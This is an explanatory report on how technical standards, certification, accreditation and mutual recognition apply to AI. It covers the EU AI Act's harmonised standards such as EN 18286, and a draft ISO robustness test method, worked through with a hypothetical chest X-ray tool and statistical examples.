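# Technical Standards, Tiered Certification and Mutual Recognition for AI Safety

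## What standards, certificates and recognition agreements do

Industries and governments use technical standards, certification and mutual recognition to check products that other people will rely on. A technical standard is a published document, agreed by a recognised body, that sets terms, methods or requirements. Certification is a written statement by an independent body that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. Under a mutual recognition agreement, countries accept each other's test results and certificates. Makers of electrical goods, aircraft and medical devices have faced such checks for decades. Regulators often make the checks stricter as the possible harm grows, which is called "tiered" certification. The two main international standards organisations set up a joint committee on artificial intelligence (AI) in 2017, and standards writers have been adapting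 the same tools to AI systems since then.

### Why anyone wants a certificate

A hospital that buys software to read chest X-rays cannot see for itself how good the software is. It does not know which images the maker used for training, and a trial on its own patients may not reveal a serious fault. Suppose that one X-ray in 200 shows a collapsed lung and that the software misses one collapsed lung in ten. A trial on 2,000 X-rays would include about ten collapsed lungs. The chance that the software finds all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so roughly a third of hospitals running this trial would see no misses. A laboratory that tested the software on 300 confirmed cases would almost certainly catch the fault, and every hospital could use its result.

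Buyers who cannot tell good products from bad ones have no reason to pay more for the good ones, which is a problem for careful makers. Regulators rarely have the staff to examine every product themselves.

Trust also requires more than legality, according to the Certification Working Group's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), a report by experts from universities, companies and non-profit groups. Payday lending and robocalls, for example, can be legal and still attract distrust. The report warns that certifiers and makers will invest in certification only if they expect customers to ask for it. In 2024 the group judged the system for certifying AI almost ready but not yet running, partly because demand was weak.

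### The chain from requirement to recognition

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), a joint standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Conformity assessment means any activity, such as testing, inspection, audit or certification, that shows whether or not requirements are met.

The chain begins with a **requirement**, which ISO/IEC define as a "need or expectation that is stated". It can be as general as "the tool must be safe" or as detailed as a minimum score. The Certification Working Group argues that governments, not standards committees, should choose the goals behind requirements by deciding what responsible AI has to achieve, and that standards should serve that decision. These choices affect later steps in the chain because an assessor can only check what has been written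 down.

A **standard** supplies the detail. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Discerning signal from noise* (2023), a study for Canada's national standards council, describes standards as established practices that participants agree by consensus and a recognised body approves. Following them is usually voluntary, but a law can make a standard compulsory or give a legal advantage to those who follow it, as EU law does with harmonised standards.

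A test measures one or more characteristics of the product using a fixed procedure. Inspectors examine the product and may use professional judgement, while auditors gather evidence on how far a company or process meets requirements set in advance. If the X-ray tool finds 285 of 300 collapsed lungs, the test result is 95%. A reviewer still has to check whether those 300 images were a suitable sample, and someone has to decide whether 95% is enough. ISO/IEC treat the review, the decision and the written statement as separate steps.

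That statement is called a **certificate** when an independent body issues it. Every certificate has a scope, which is the range of things or characteristics it covers. A certificate conveys assurance, but ISO/IEC note that it is not by itself a contractual or legal guarantee.

**Accreditation** is formal confirmation that a laboratory or certifier is competent to do its work. A technical report from the European standards organisations, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), sets out the whole structure in five levels, with standards at each. Take a company that wants a certificate for the way it manages AI:

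- The company follows ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems (level 5).
- The certifier follows ISO/IEC 42006, which contains the rules for auditing such systems (level 4).
- The certifier also follows ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems of any kind (level 3).
- An accreditation body checks that the certifier is competent to do this work (level 2).
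- The accreditation body follows a standard of its own, ISO/IEC 17011 (level 1).

Nobody stands above level 1, so accreditation bodies evaluate one another.

These peer evaluations are also the basis for **recognition abroad**. Two international associations of accreditation bodies used to run separate recognition arrangements, one mainly for laboratories and one mainly for certifiers. On 1 January 2026 a single organisation with a single arrangement replaced them, according to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations* (2026). Britain's accreditation body, UKAS, sums up the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere" in *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* (2026). Recognition has practical consequences for exporters, and the Schwartz Reisman Institute counts technical requirements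 among the top concerns about trade barriers.

### Who writes the standards, and what is in them

Four names recur in any account of AI standards:

- **ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42** is the joint ISO and IEC committee that writes international AI standards.
- **CEN-CENELEC JTC 21** is its European counterpart, and much of its work supports EU law.
- **NIST**, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a federal agency that develops measurement methods and voluntary guidance, including a framework for managing AI risk.
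- **National accreditation bodies** check the certifiers and laboratories. Examples are UKAS in Britain, the Standards Council of Canada, the ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States and the Singapore Accreditation Council.

Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from July 2026, reports 44 published standards and 48 in development at SC 42, and 18 published and 35 in development at JTC 21. These standards are very different kinds of documents, and a product could fail only some of them.

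| Kind of standard | What it fixes | Example from Portail Qualité | What it might contain for an X-ray tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology | The meaning of words | ISO/IEC 22989, AI concepts and terminology | An agreed meaning for "training data" |
| Management process | How an organisation runs its work | ISO/IEC 42001, AI management systems | A duty to put someone in charge of reported errors |
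| Test method | How to measure something | ISO/IEC 24029 series, robustness of neural networks | A procedure for measuring accuracy on blurred images |
| Performance requirement | The result a product must reach | No clear example among the major titles | A minimum share of collapsed lungs found |

The gap in the last row matters because two companies can follow the same test method exactly, and both advertise that they do, even though one tool finds 98% of collapsed lungs and the other 80%. Without a performance requirement, a test method produces a score but sets no pass mark. Some drafts may eventually include such requirements, such as the European draft on cybersecurity specifications for AI systems, but none of the major titles on the data sheet indicates a minimum score for any type of AI product.

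### What is assessed, and by whom

An assessor can examine an organisation, a development process, or a product or model. An assessment of an organisation covers its policies, responsibilities and handling of risk across all its work. An assessment of a development process follows one product through data collection, training, testing and updates. Only an assessment of the product or model itself measures how well it performs. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, for example, covers a vendor's management, so a hospital cannot use it to judge how often the vendor's software misses a collapsed lung.

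Assessors still have good reason to examine the process, because nobody can test software exhaustively. CEN-CENELEC report that under the EU's former medical device laws, software makers could in principle choose routes that relied on checking the product but, for this reason, assessors insisted on examining the full quality system as well. They wanted to know whether the maker used state-of-the-art methods to develop the software and monitor it after sale. The current law has dropped that obligation, yet CEN-CENELEC know of no software maker that has gone back to the product-checking routes. A good process makes faults less likely but does not measure how many remain, so buyers have reason to want test results too.

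The assessor can be the maker (first party), the customer (second party) or an independent body (third party). ISO/IEC classify assessors by whose interest they represent and who controls their work. A consultant whom the maker hires and directs to carry out an internal audit therefore still counts as first party. A regulator that protects consumers can count as second party because it represents the users' interest. A maker can vouch for its own product in a declaration, but only an independent body can issue a certificate.

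Each type of assessor has a weakness. The maker knows the product best but gains the most from a pass. A customer wants the truth but may lack access and expertise, and the next customer has to repeat the work. An independent body can assess the product once for everybody, provided that it is competent and independent in practice. According to CEN-CENELEC, the procedures in EU product law range from "module A", in which the maker alone vouches for the product, to "module H1", in which an outside assessor examines both the quality system and the product's design. The procedures in the EU's AI Act correspond to these two modules.

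### One X-ray tool in three countries

A hypothetical German company makes software that marks collapsed lungs and other conditions on chest X-rays. It sells the tool first in Germany, then in the United States, then in Canada.

EU law on medical devices applies in Germany. Most medical software falls into a class that requires assessment by a notified body, an assessor designated by an EU member state. The notified body audits the maker's quality management system, typically against ISO 13485, the international standard for makers of medical devices. It also examines the software's technical documentation.

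The AI Act will add to this. Devices that contain AI and need a notified body, such as diagnostic imaging software, belong to the Act's high-risk tier, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains. The duties for such products start on 2 August 2028, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), and the notified body is to check compliance as part of the device assessment. These duties may never apply, because a separate proposal to reform the device laws would remove medical devices from the requirements by default, as Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* describes. At the end of September 2026, TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing companies, whose members have a commercial interest in the outcome, was still campaigning against that change in *EU-Beratungen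 zu MDR/IVDR* (2026).

In the United States, the company deals with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and two checks are repeated for different reasons. The first is the check on the tool. For software of this type, the FDA usually asks whether it is substantially equivalent to a device already on the American market, which the German assessor had no reason to ask. The company can reuse much of the clinical evidence, but someone has to judge it again because the rules differ.

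The second check concerns the quality system, where the rules have nearly converged. On 2 February 2026 the FDA began to enforce a regulation that incorporates ISO 13485, the standard the company already follows. But FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026) states that a certificate of conformance to ISO 13485 will not exempt a manufacturer from inspection. An American investigator may therefore review procedures that a German auditor has already checked against the same standard. This check is repeated mainly **because the result is not accepted**, though the FDA has also added some requirements of its own. The FDA also points out that its inspectors assess compliance with US regulations and choose their visits by risk, whereas private auditors assess conformance to a standard and come every year.

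Accreditation does not solve this problem for the company. The global arrangement commits accreditation bodies to trust one another's work, but regulators decide for themselves whether to rely on the resulting certificates. The IAF in effect concedes this by advising regulators to prepare to write the new arrangement into their laws.

Canada has made that kind of decision, but for a different audit. MedDeviceGuide's *MDSAP Audit*, a trade guide, reports that all devices except those in the lowest-risk class need a certificate from the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP). An authorised organisation audits the maker once, based on ISO 13485, for the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. The EU is only an observer, according to *FDA Audit Policy for Medical Devices*, so the company's German audit does not count and an auditor must examine the same quality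 system again. Most of that work, too, is repeated **because the result is not accepted**, although the audit also covers some country-specific points. Health Canada, the national regulator, decides on the tool's own licence under Canadian device classes and law, so that check recurs **because the rules differ**.

Entering the American market before going through the single audit cost the company money. The FDA accepts MDSAP reports as a substitute for its routine inspections, according to FDA's *Third Party Inspection (Devices)*, so one report could have served both North American regulators if the company had done the audit first.

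An agreement to accept each other's results could spare the company repeated audits of its quality system, but not the American review of the tool, because even a fully trusted German assessor has not checked the tool against American rules. To avoid that second review, the countries would need common rules or would have to accept each other's different rules as equivalent. The device industry is asking for the easier step, which is accepting audit results. MedTech Europe's *MDR/IVDR revision* (2026) calls for full EU membership of MDSAP and for its certificates to be used towards the CE marking that a device needs for sale in the EU. The manufacturers' association expects lower costs and faster access for patients with no loss of safety. The savings are plausible, but the safety claim depends on whether MDSAP auditors examine a maker's software as closely as a notified body would, and joining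 the programme would not by itself ensure that they do.

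## How an AI standard is written and gains legal force

SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, and JTC 21, its European counterpart, work in much the same way. National standards bodies appoint experts, the experts write a draft, and the national bodies vote on it. An international standard is finished once ISO and IEC publish it. A European standard can gain legal force if the European Commission requested it and later accepts the result.

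### The international stages

ISO and IEC number the stages of a standard's development, and the European organisations use the same numbers.

| Stage | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Proposal | A member proposes a new standard | Countries that take part in the committee's work vote, and several must offer experts |
| 20 Preparation | A working group writes a first draft | The experts, by consensus |
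| 30 Committee | National bodies comment on the draft (committees can skip this stage) | The committee, by consensus |
| 40 Enquiry | All members receive the draft for 12 weeks | National bodies vote and comment |
| 50 Approval | Members receive a final text | National bodies vote yes or no |
| 60 Publication | ISO and IEC publish the standard | No further vote |

Consensus in this system means that no important group keeps up its opposition on a substantial point, so it does not require unanimity. The rules are stricter for the formal votes at the enquiry and approval stages, where two-thirds of the participating countries that vote must be in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative. If 30 participating countries vote and no other member does, eight votes against will stop a draft that 22 countries support. Drafters therefore have good reason to settle disputes early,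 often by making a requirement more general. This may be one reason so few AI standards contain a pass mark, since a number is easier to object to than a duty to "define criteria".

The process usually takes 18 months to three years. If the enquiry leads to no technical changes, the committee can skip the approval vote. Publication alone does not change anyone's legal duties.

### From a Commission request to a presumption

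Since 1985, EU product laws have set "essential requirements" and left the technical details to European standards, as the European Commission explained in February 2026 in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The AI Act follows this model. It requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, for example, but does not set the level. A harmonised standard is supposed to fill that gap, and it goes through six steps:

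1. The Commission sends the standards organisations a request that lists the legal requirements to cover. It sent CEN and CENELEC a first request on AI in 2023, before the AI Act was law, and an amended one in 2025.
2. Working groups in JTC 21 write the draft. Seven Commission officials follow the committee's work as observers. They explain the law but do not draft or vote.
3. The national bodies hold a public enquiry, in which any interested party can comment, and then vote.
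4. The national bodies hold a second, formal vote on the revised text.
5. The Commission reviews the standard against the AI Act and its own request.
6. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

Only the sixth step creates the presumption of conformity. The European Commission writes in its guide to the standards that this presumption "shifts the regulatory burden of proof", so an authority that doubts a system has to show that the system breaks the law. Companies may use other methods, but they then have to show that those methods satisfy the Act. For some biometric systems, a provider that has not applied harmonised standards must also go to a notified body for the assessment.

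The Commission uses a checklist to review whether a standard's tests are reproducible, whether its wording leaves room for arbitrary choices, and whether it wrongly tries to interpret the law. Even after the standard is cited, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference.

### The first standard to complete the route

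EN 18286 was the first standard to complete this process for the AI Act. It sets requirements for a quality management system, meaning the procedures a provider (the company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name) uses to keep its systems within the law. The enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), dates from October 2025. The vote on formal approval closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July and its legal effect to 14 October, when a Commission decision citing it appeared in the Official Journal, about a year after the enquiry draft.

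The presumption of conformity under EN 18286 covers only the legal requirements listed in Annex ZA, a table at the back of the standard that matches articles of the law with its clauses. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* therefore exaggerates when it says "This standard changes everything". In the enquiry draft, the table covered all 13 elements of a quality management system listed in Article 17(1) of the AI Act, including testing procedures, data management and the reporting of serious incidents. It also covered the basic duty to draw up technical documentation and the duty to monitor a system after sale.

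The draft table marked Article 17(2) as "not covered". That paragraph lets providers scale the system to the size of their organisation. The entry on risk management came with a condition, since it counted only if the provider also had a risk management system that complied with Article 9. The published table differs in places from the draft, but the standard's subject is still Article 17. The requirements for the AI system itself belong to other standards, which the draft listed as follows:

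| Requirement in the AI Act | Standard planned in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | prEN 18228 |
| Quality and governance of data (Article 10) | prEN 18284 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight (Articles 12 to 14) | prEN 18229-1 |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | prEN 18229-2 |
| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | prEN 18282 |

The hypothetical German maker of X-ray software already runs a quality system under ISO 13485, and the draft encourages such companies to add the new requirements to their existing processes. Doing so would give the company a presumption of conformity for its testing procedures, but not for how many collapsed lungs the software finds.

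Under one criterion in the Commission's checklist, requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. EN 18286 has clauses on competence and resources. This exception is hard to avoid because Article 17 itself regulates the organisation, but it makes the first AI standard with legal force unusual in EU product law.

### Robustness, delays and new dates

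Work on robustness has moved much more slowly. In October 2025, one planned standard still covered both robustness and accuracy. Robustness is now a separate project, Part 5 of the same series. It began on 4 August 2026, about three weeks after EN 18286 was adopted, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in the project list of DIN, Germany's national standards body. DIN lists no reason for the split. The most likely explanation is that experts can agree more easily on how a company should organise its tests than on which disturbances a system must withstand, and how well.

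Delays have affected the whole programme. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft that JTC 21 had produced for the AI Act. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that they found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together.

CEN and CENELEC responded in October 2025 with two exceptional measures, described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for information and final comments. The national bodies would skip the formal vote on any draft whose enquiry went well. CEN and CENELEC aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

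Under the second measure, comments from the enquiry would be held over for the next version of the standard, so a text with known faults could reach the Commission and gain legal force. The Commission's review limits that danger, but rejecting a faulty text would also lose the time that the measure saved. The measure seems not to have been used for EN 18286, since the catalogue records a formal vote.

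Legislators also gave everyone more time. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, names the late standards as one reason why compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. The other reason was that member states were slow to set up their authorities and assessment systems. The main dates are now:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and law enforcement. This is a delay of 16 months, as Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports.
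- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system took effect as scheduled on 2 August 2026. The Commission had proposed linking the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards, but the final law sets fixed dates, so those duties will begin even if some standards are missing.

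Robustness may well be among them. If the new project takes as long as EN 18286 did from enquiry to citation, its draft has to enter enquiry by early December 2026 for the standard to gain legal force before the Annex III duties start. The experts would have four months from the project's registration to finish that draft. They can reuse material from the earlier joint draft, but the timetable is still very tight. The 2028 date is more realistic, because the enquiry could then start as late as the summer of 2027.

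### The Commission's fallback

The AI Act allows the Commission to write the missing rules itself, as "common specifications", if the standards organisations refuse a request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that do not match the request or do too little to protect fundamental rights. It may do so only when no suitable harmonised standard has been cited and none is likely to be cited within a reasonable time. A system that follows common specifications gets the same presumption of conformity. Companies would also feel more pressure to follow them than a standard, because a provider that prefers another method has to show that it is at least equivalent.

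So far the Commission has been reluctant to use this power. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans for common specifications and might fill the gaps with guidance instead, but that it would reconsider if the finished standards failed its review. Guidance is quicker to produce, but it creates no presumption of conformity. Common specifications on robustness would require the Commission to answer the same technical questions that have delayed JTC 21, without a committee's consensus to support its answers.

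### Why Europe did not simply adopt the ISO/IEC texts

European standards organisations normally prefer international standards. The Vienna Agreement between ISO and CEN allows them to develop a text jointly with ISO and hold parallel votes on it. The AI programme includes some shared texts, such as those on logging and evaluating language systems. For two of its central standards, on quality management and risk management, JTC 21 chose to write European texts instead.

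The main reason is that ISO's management standards and the AI Act define "risk" differently. The ISO standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, define it as the effect of uncertainty, and an organisation that follows them manages uncertainty about its own objectives. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If the X-ray software misses a rare type of collapsed lung and few hospitals would notice, this could be a minor risk to the company's objectives, but it is a grave one for the patient.

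The European Commission examined whether ISO/IEC 42001 could support Article 17 and ruled it out, citing "foundational differences" over risk and over the purpose of the management system. The objection applies at least as strongly to a standard on risk management. The draft European standard EN 18286 also narrows "quality" to mean compliance with legal requirements, whereas ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, includes what customers expect.

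Joint development would have raised a further difficulty, because countries outside Europe would have voted on the wording of a text meant to carry out EU law. Developing a separate European standard creates some duplicate work for companies that sell worldwide. According to a comparison in the draft, most of its main clauses have a counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001, so a company that already follows the international standard can reuse much of its work. However, the company cannot use its ISO/IEC certificate to claim the presumption of conformity.

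### The American route

The United States has no equivalent of citation in the Official Journal for AI standards. NIST typically publishes a draft, invites comments and then issues a final version on its own authority, without a vote by national bodies. The document gains force when others adopt it, for example when an agency writes it into a contract or a state refers to it in law. Under an AI law that Texas passed in 2025, substantial compliance with a NIST risk profile can support a company's defence. NIST also began a pilot project in 2025 to write "zero drafts", early texts that private standards bodies can take over and develop.

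A centre within NIST handles work on the most capable models. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By autumn 2026 NIST was using the abbreviation CAISSI, apparently for the same body under a new name. On 24 November the centre asked for public comments on a draft, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). In AI testing, "uplift" usually means the extra ability a system gives its users, such as someone trying to make a weapon.

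The centre also works with companies. In October, Scale, which supplies data and tests for AI, published a benchmark called DualChem. It is the first from its partnership with the centre and should help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST also has its own testing programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, which uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas.

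NIST can publish a test method without waiting for about 30 countries to agree, which helps when models change every few months. But developers usually face no penalty for ignoring the method, and they gain no general legal presumption by following it.

### Disputes over who writes the standards

Because harmonised standards have legal effects, critics ask why private organisations should write them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the meeting minutes.

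The Commission replied that industry has the necessary expertise and is the main user of the standards. It also cited a questionnaire in JTC 21, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the participants. But the Commission admitted that it holds no official statistics, and the committee's online platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert, so outsiders cannot check how many of the "independents" advise large companies. It is also hard to tell from headcounts who has the time to write the text. The Commission acknowledged that, despite EU funding, the length and cost of the process make it hard for groups representing consumers, workers, small firms and the environment to take part.

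Some of those groups do hold influential positions. The association for small businesses leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Europe's trade union confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness. The environmental coalition seems to follow the work without actively participating in the technical discussions.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and meaningfully reviews their work. She still urged it to press them for more transparency. Her finding concerns only the Commission's conduct, because CEN and CENELEC are private organisations. It does not establish that JTC 21 has a fair balance of interests, and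 the complainant's case for publishing affiliations remains strong.

A second dispute is about access to the finished texts. Standards bodies sell their standards to pay for their work, so citizens may have to buy a document that helps determine what the law requires. The European Commission refused a request from two non-profit organisations, one of them Carl Malamud's Public.Resource.Org, for standards mainly on toy safety. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice overturned that refusal, finding an "overriding public interest" in disclosure, as Euronews (2024) reported.

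The Commission accepts that it must disclose harmonised standards that form part of EU law. In its view, a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited, so the judgment helps readers obtain EN 18286 but not an early draft on robustness. It also argues that releasing minutes and other working papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026, notes that the court did not settle that point. Public enquiries give readers some access to drafts, and Greece's national standards body put the draft of EN 18286 online. By the time of an enquiry, however, the experts have already made most of the important choices.

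The hardest objection to answer is that standards leave value judgments to engineers. The AI Act requires providers to reduce risks until the remaining risk is acceptable. If the X-ray software marks more images as suspicious, it will miss fewer collapsed lungs, but more healthy patients will undergo further examination. Engineers can measure both effects, but they have no special authority to decide how many false alarms are worth one detected case.

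Defenders of the system point out that the Commission reviews the committee's text, governments and the European Parliament can object, and common specifications are available if a standard neglects fundamental rights. These checks work better against a standard that openly makes a bad choice than against one that leaves the choice to the company. The draft of EN 18286 suggests that providers consult the people a system may affect, including on what level of risk is acceptable, but only in a non-binding annex.

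The Commission's own checklist makes this harder to fix, because standards writers following it have to avoid interpreting the law and also leave no room for arbitrary choices. Where the only legal criterion is "acceptable", a committee has to interpret the law to set a limit, but without a limit the provider decides what is acceptable. Legislators or regulators could resolve this by setting the limit themselves for particular uses, with engineers advising on what a test can measure.

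## Turning robustness into a test with a pass mark

Robustness is a system's ability to maintain its performance when inputs or conditions change, by accident or by attack. Software that reads chest X-rays well in one hospital may do worse on blurred images or on images from an unfamiliar scanner. The AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to limit such drops in performance. A laboratory cannot check whether a system meets this requirement until someone has chosen what to measure, under which conditions, and what result is good enough.

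### What Article 15 leaves open

Article 15 of the Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, accuracy and cybersecurity throughout a system's lifecycle. A later paragraph, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which sounds stricter. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) read the second phrase as an explanation of the first, so that an appropriate level of robustness is the highest one possible. But they add that the Act takes account of the system's purpose and the state of the art, and accepts some remaining risk. A provider can therefore stop short of perfection, but the Act does not specify what level is enough.

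The legislators knew that measures were missing, because Article 15 also tells the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The paragraph that requires providers to declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use does not mention robustness. A hospital may therefore read that a tool is 95% accurate without learning how far that figure falls on blurred images.

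*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) divides the missing detail into "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". A pass mark also needs a "by how much". For the X-ray tool, a complete requirement might be that the share of collapsed lungs it finds (of what) falls by less than 5 percentage points (by how much) when a patient's movement blurs the image to a stated degree (to what).

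Nolte and colleagues warn that a model may look more robust under some accuracy metrics than under others. Suppose a tool checks 2,000 ordinary X-rays, ten of which show a collapsed lung, and finds all ten on clear images but only five on blurred ones. If nothing else changes, its overall accuracy falls by a quarter of a point, while the share of collapsed lungs it finds falls by 50 points. A maker could truthfully report only the fall in overall accuracy, leaving out that the tool misses half the collapsed lungs when images are blurred.

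### The draft test method, step by step

The international standards on robustness are the ISO/IEC 24029 series, which covers neural networks, the type of AI model behind most image and language systems. Part 1, ISO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), gives an overview and defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances", which no finite test can establish. Part 2 explains how to prove robustness mathematically. Part 3 covers statistical tests and comes closest to a pass mark. ISO (2025) circulated a draft of Part 3 for comment in December 2025. Voting closed on 28 April 2026, and ISO lists the document as under development. Europe has only just started work on its own robustness standard, so Part 3 is the best available guide to what a robustness test with a pass mark may involve.

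For the maker of the X-ray tool, the method would work roughly as follows:

1. Define the domain of use, meaning the inputs that the tool should handle. This could be frontal chest images of adults, from listed types of scanner, above a minimum resolution.
2. List the disturbances ("perturbations") that the tool should withstand, with their type, range and strength, and justify the list.
3. Decide whether each test concerns unusual conditions inside the domain or conditions outside it.
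4. State how the tool should respond, for example by giving the same answer as before.
5. Collect or create suitable test data.
6. Choose a measure and fix a threshold.
7. Test each disturbance separately where possible, then in meaningful combinations.
8. Repeat the assessment once the tool is in use.

The draft describes two ways to find disturbances. A maker can start from the domain and go through everything that may vary, such as the patient's posture or the exposure, or start from failures in the field and work back to their causes. The second way finds problems nobody thought of, but only after they have occurred.

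ISO illustrates step 3 with speech recognition for the German of Germany. Background noise and rare words test "in-domain" robustness, while Austrian German tests "out-of-distribution" robustness. Familiar inputs in a different mix can also be out of distribution. A system built for equal numbers of male and female speakers may perform differently for a group that is 80% male. If the X-ray tool's domain is limited to adults, slightly blurred images would be in-domain and images of children would be outside it. A good result on children would help the hospital know what to expect if someone used the tool on a child by mistake, but it would not extend the tool's domain to children.

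The draft also treats deliberate attacks as part of in-domain robustness. According to Nolte and colleagues, however, Article 15 of the EU AI Act treats unintended causes of failure as robustness and deliberate ones as cybersecurity, with slightly weaker wording for cybersecurity. A company that follows Part 3 would therefore have to use one set of results to show that it meets two paragraphs of the law and, under the European plans, two different standards.

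A maker can test robustness with three kinds of data. It can take one ordinary dataset and disturb it automatically. It can use matched pairs, such as a clear and a blurred image of the same patient. Or it can compare two separate sets, one normal and one disturbed, which may come from different hospitals. Separate sets are often more realistic, but the hospitals may also differ in ways that aren't being tested.

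The rule on combinations leaves makers a lot of discretion. Five disturbances can be combined in 26 ways, counting combinations of two or more, and the draft does not specify which are "meaningful". Makers may also divide the domain into regions with separate thresholds, as long as they justify the division and it does not skew the result.

The draft recommends retesting the tool before it reaches a patient, because moving a network to different hardware can change its arithmetic slightly. During use, the maker must regularly collect representative data and apply the original thresholds to them, more often where the risk is higher. If the tool keeps learning, the maker has to test each updated version on old as well as new data. Otherwise an update that helps with a new scanner could make the tool worse on the old one without anyone noticing.

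### Three measures and their pass rules

The draft contains three measures with a pass rule:

| Measure | Formula | The system passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | D = A(normal) − A(disturbed), where A is accuracy or another performance score | D is below the threshold |
| Failure rate | F = k / n, where k is the number of failed tests out of n | F is below the threshold |
| Violation probability | V = the probability that a disturbance drawn at random breaks the required property | V is below a critical probability |

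The failure rate suits tests with a clear expected response. A tester could rotate each X-ray by three degrees and count how often the tool changes its answer. No radiologist has to label the images, because the tester only compares the tool's answers with each other. But a tool that answers "healthy" every time would have a failure rate of zero. The performance drop has a similar weakness, since a tool that is right 60% of the time on both clear and blurred images has no drop. So a robustness threshold only makes sense alongside a minimum level of accuracy.

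The draft describes two further measures, based on how well a model separates its classes and on the geometry of its outputs. ISO recommends them only for comparing models, so they rank models without setting a pass mark.

For all three measures in the table, ISO requires the maker to set a threshold "ahead of the assessment" that fits the task, the domain and good practice, and to document its reasons. But a maker that sets no threshold at the outset may set one during development, taking into account how the system performs at that point. A company could find in an early trial that its tool loses 4 points, choose a limit of 5, and then hold the official test. The draft does not suggest a threshold for any use.

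### A worked example

Suppose the company tests its tool on 2,000 clear X-rays and on 2,000 blurred X-rays of other patients. Half the images in each set show a collapsed lung. The tool is right on 1,900 clear images (95%) and on 1,820 blurred ones (91%). The tool passes under the draft's rule because the 4-point drop is below the 5-point threshold.

A different sample of patients would have given a somewhat different result. The standard error, which measures this variation, is

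√(0.95 × 0.05 / 2,000 + 0.91 × 0.09 / 2,000) ≈ 0.008, or 0.8 points.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, so it runs from about 2.4 to 5.6 points. The estimate meets the 5-point limit, but the upper end of the interval exceeds it, so the data are compatible with a tool that breaks the limit.

The draft compares the measured value with the threshold but has no rule for sampling error, which matters most for tools near that threshold. A tool whose true drop was 5.5 points would pass a test of this size about 28% of the time. Its maker could raise that chance to 62% by running the test on three fresh samples and reporting the best result.

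A stricter rule would require the upper end of the interval to be below 5 points. This would protect patients better, but it would also fail more tools whose true drop is below 5 points. With 2,000 images per set, the measured drop would have to be about 3.4 points or less, so a tool with a true drop of 4 points would fail roughly three times out of four.

The company can narrow the interval by testing more. If the percentages stayed the same, about 5,000 images in each set would bring the upper end down to 5 points. It could also use matched pairs, testing the tool on the 2,000 clear images and on computer-blurred copies of them. Suppose the blur turns 90 right answers into wrong ones and 10 wrong answers into right ones. The drop is again 4 points, but differences between patients no longer add noise, so the interval shrinks to between 3.0 and just under 5.0 points and the tool passes even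 the strict rule. However, computer-made blur may not look like the blur from a patient who coughs, so an assessor should ask how the company made its test data before comparing its result with anyone else's.

### When a test finds no failures

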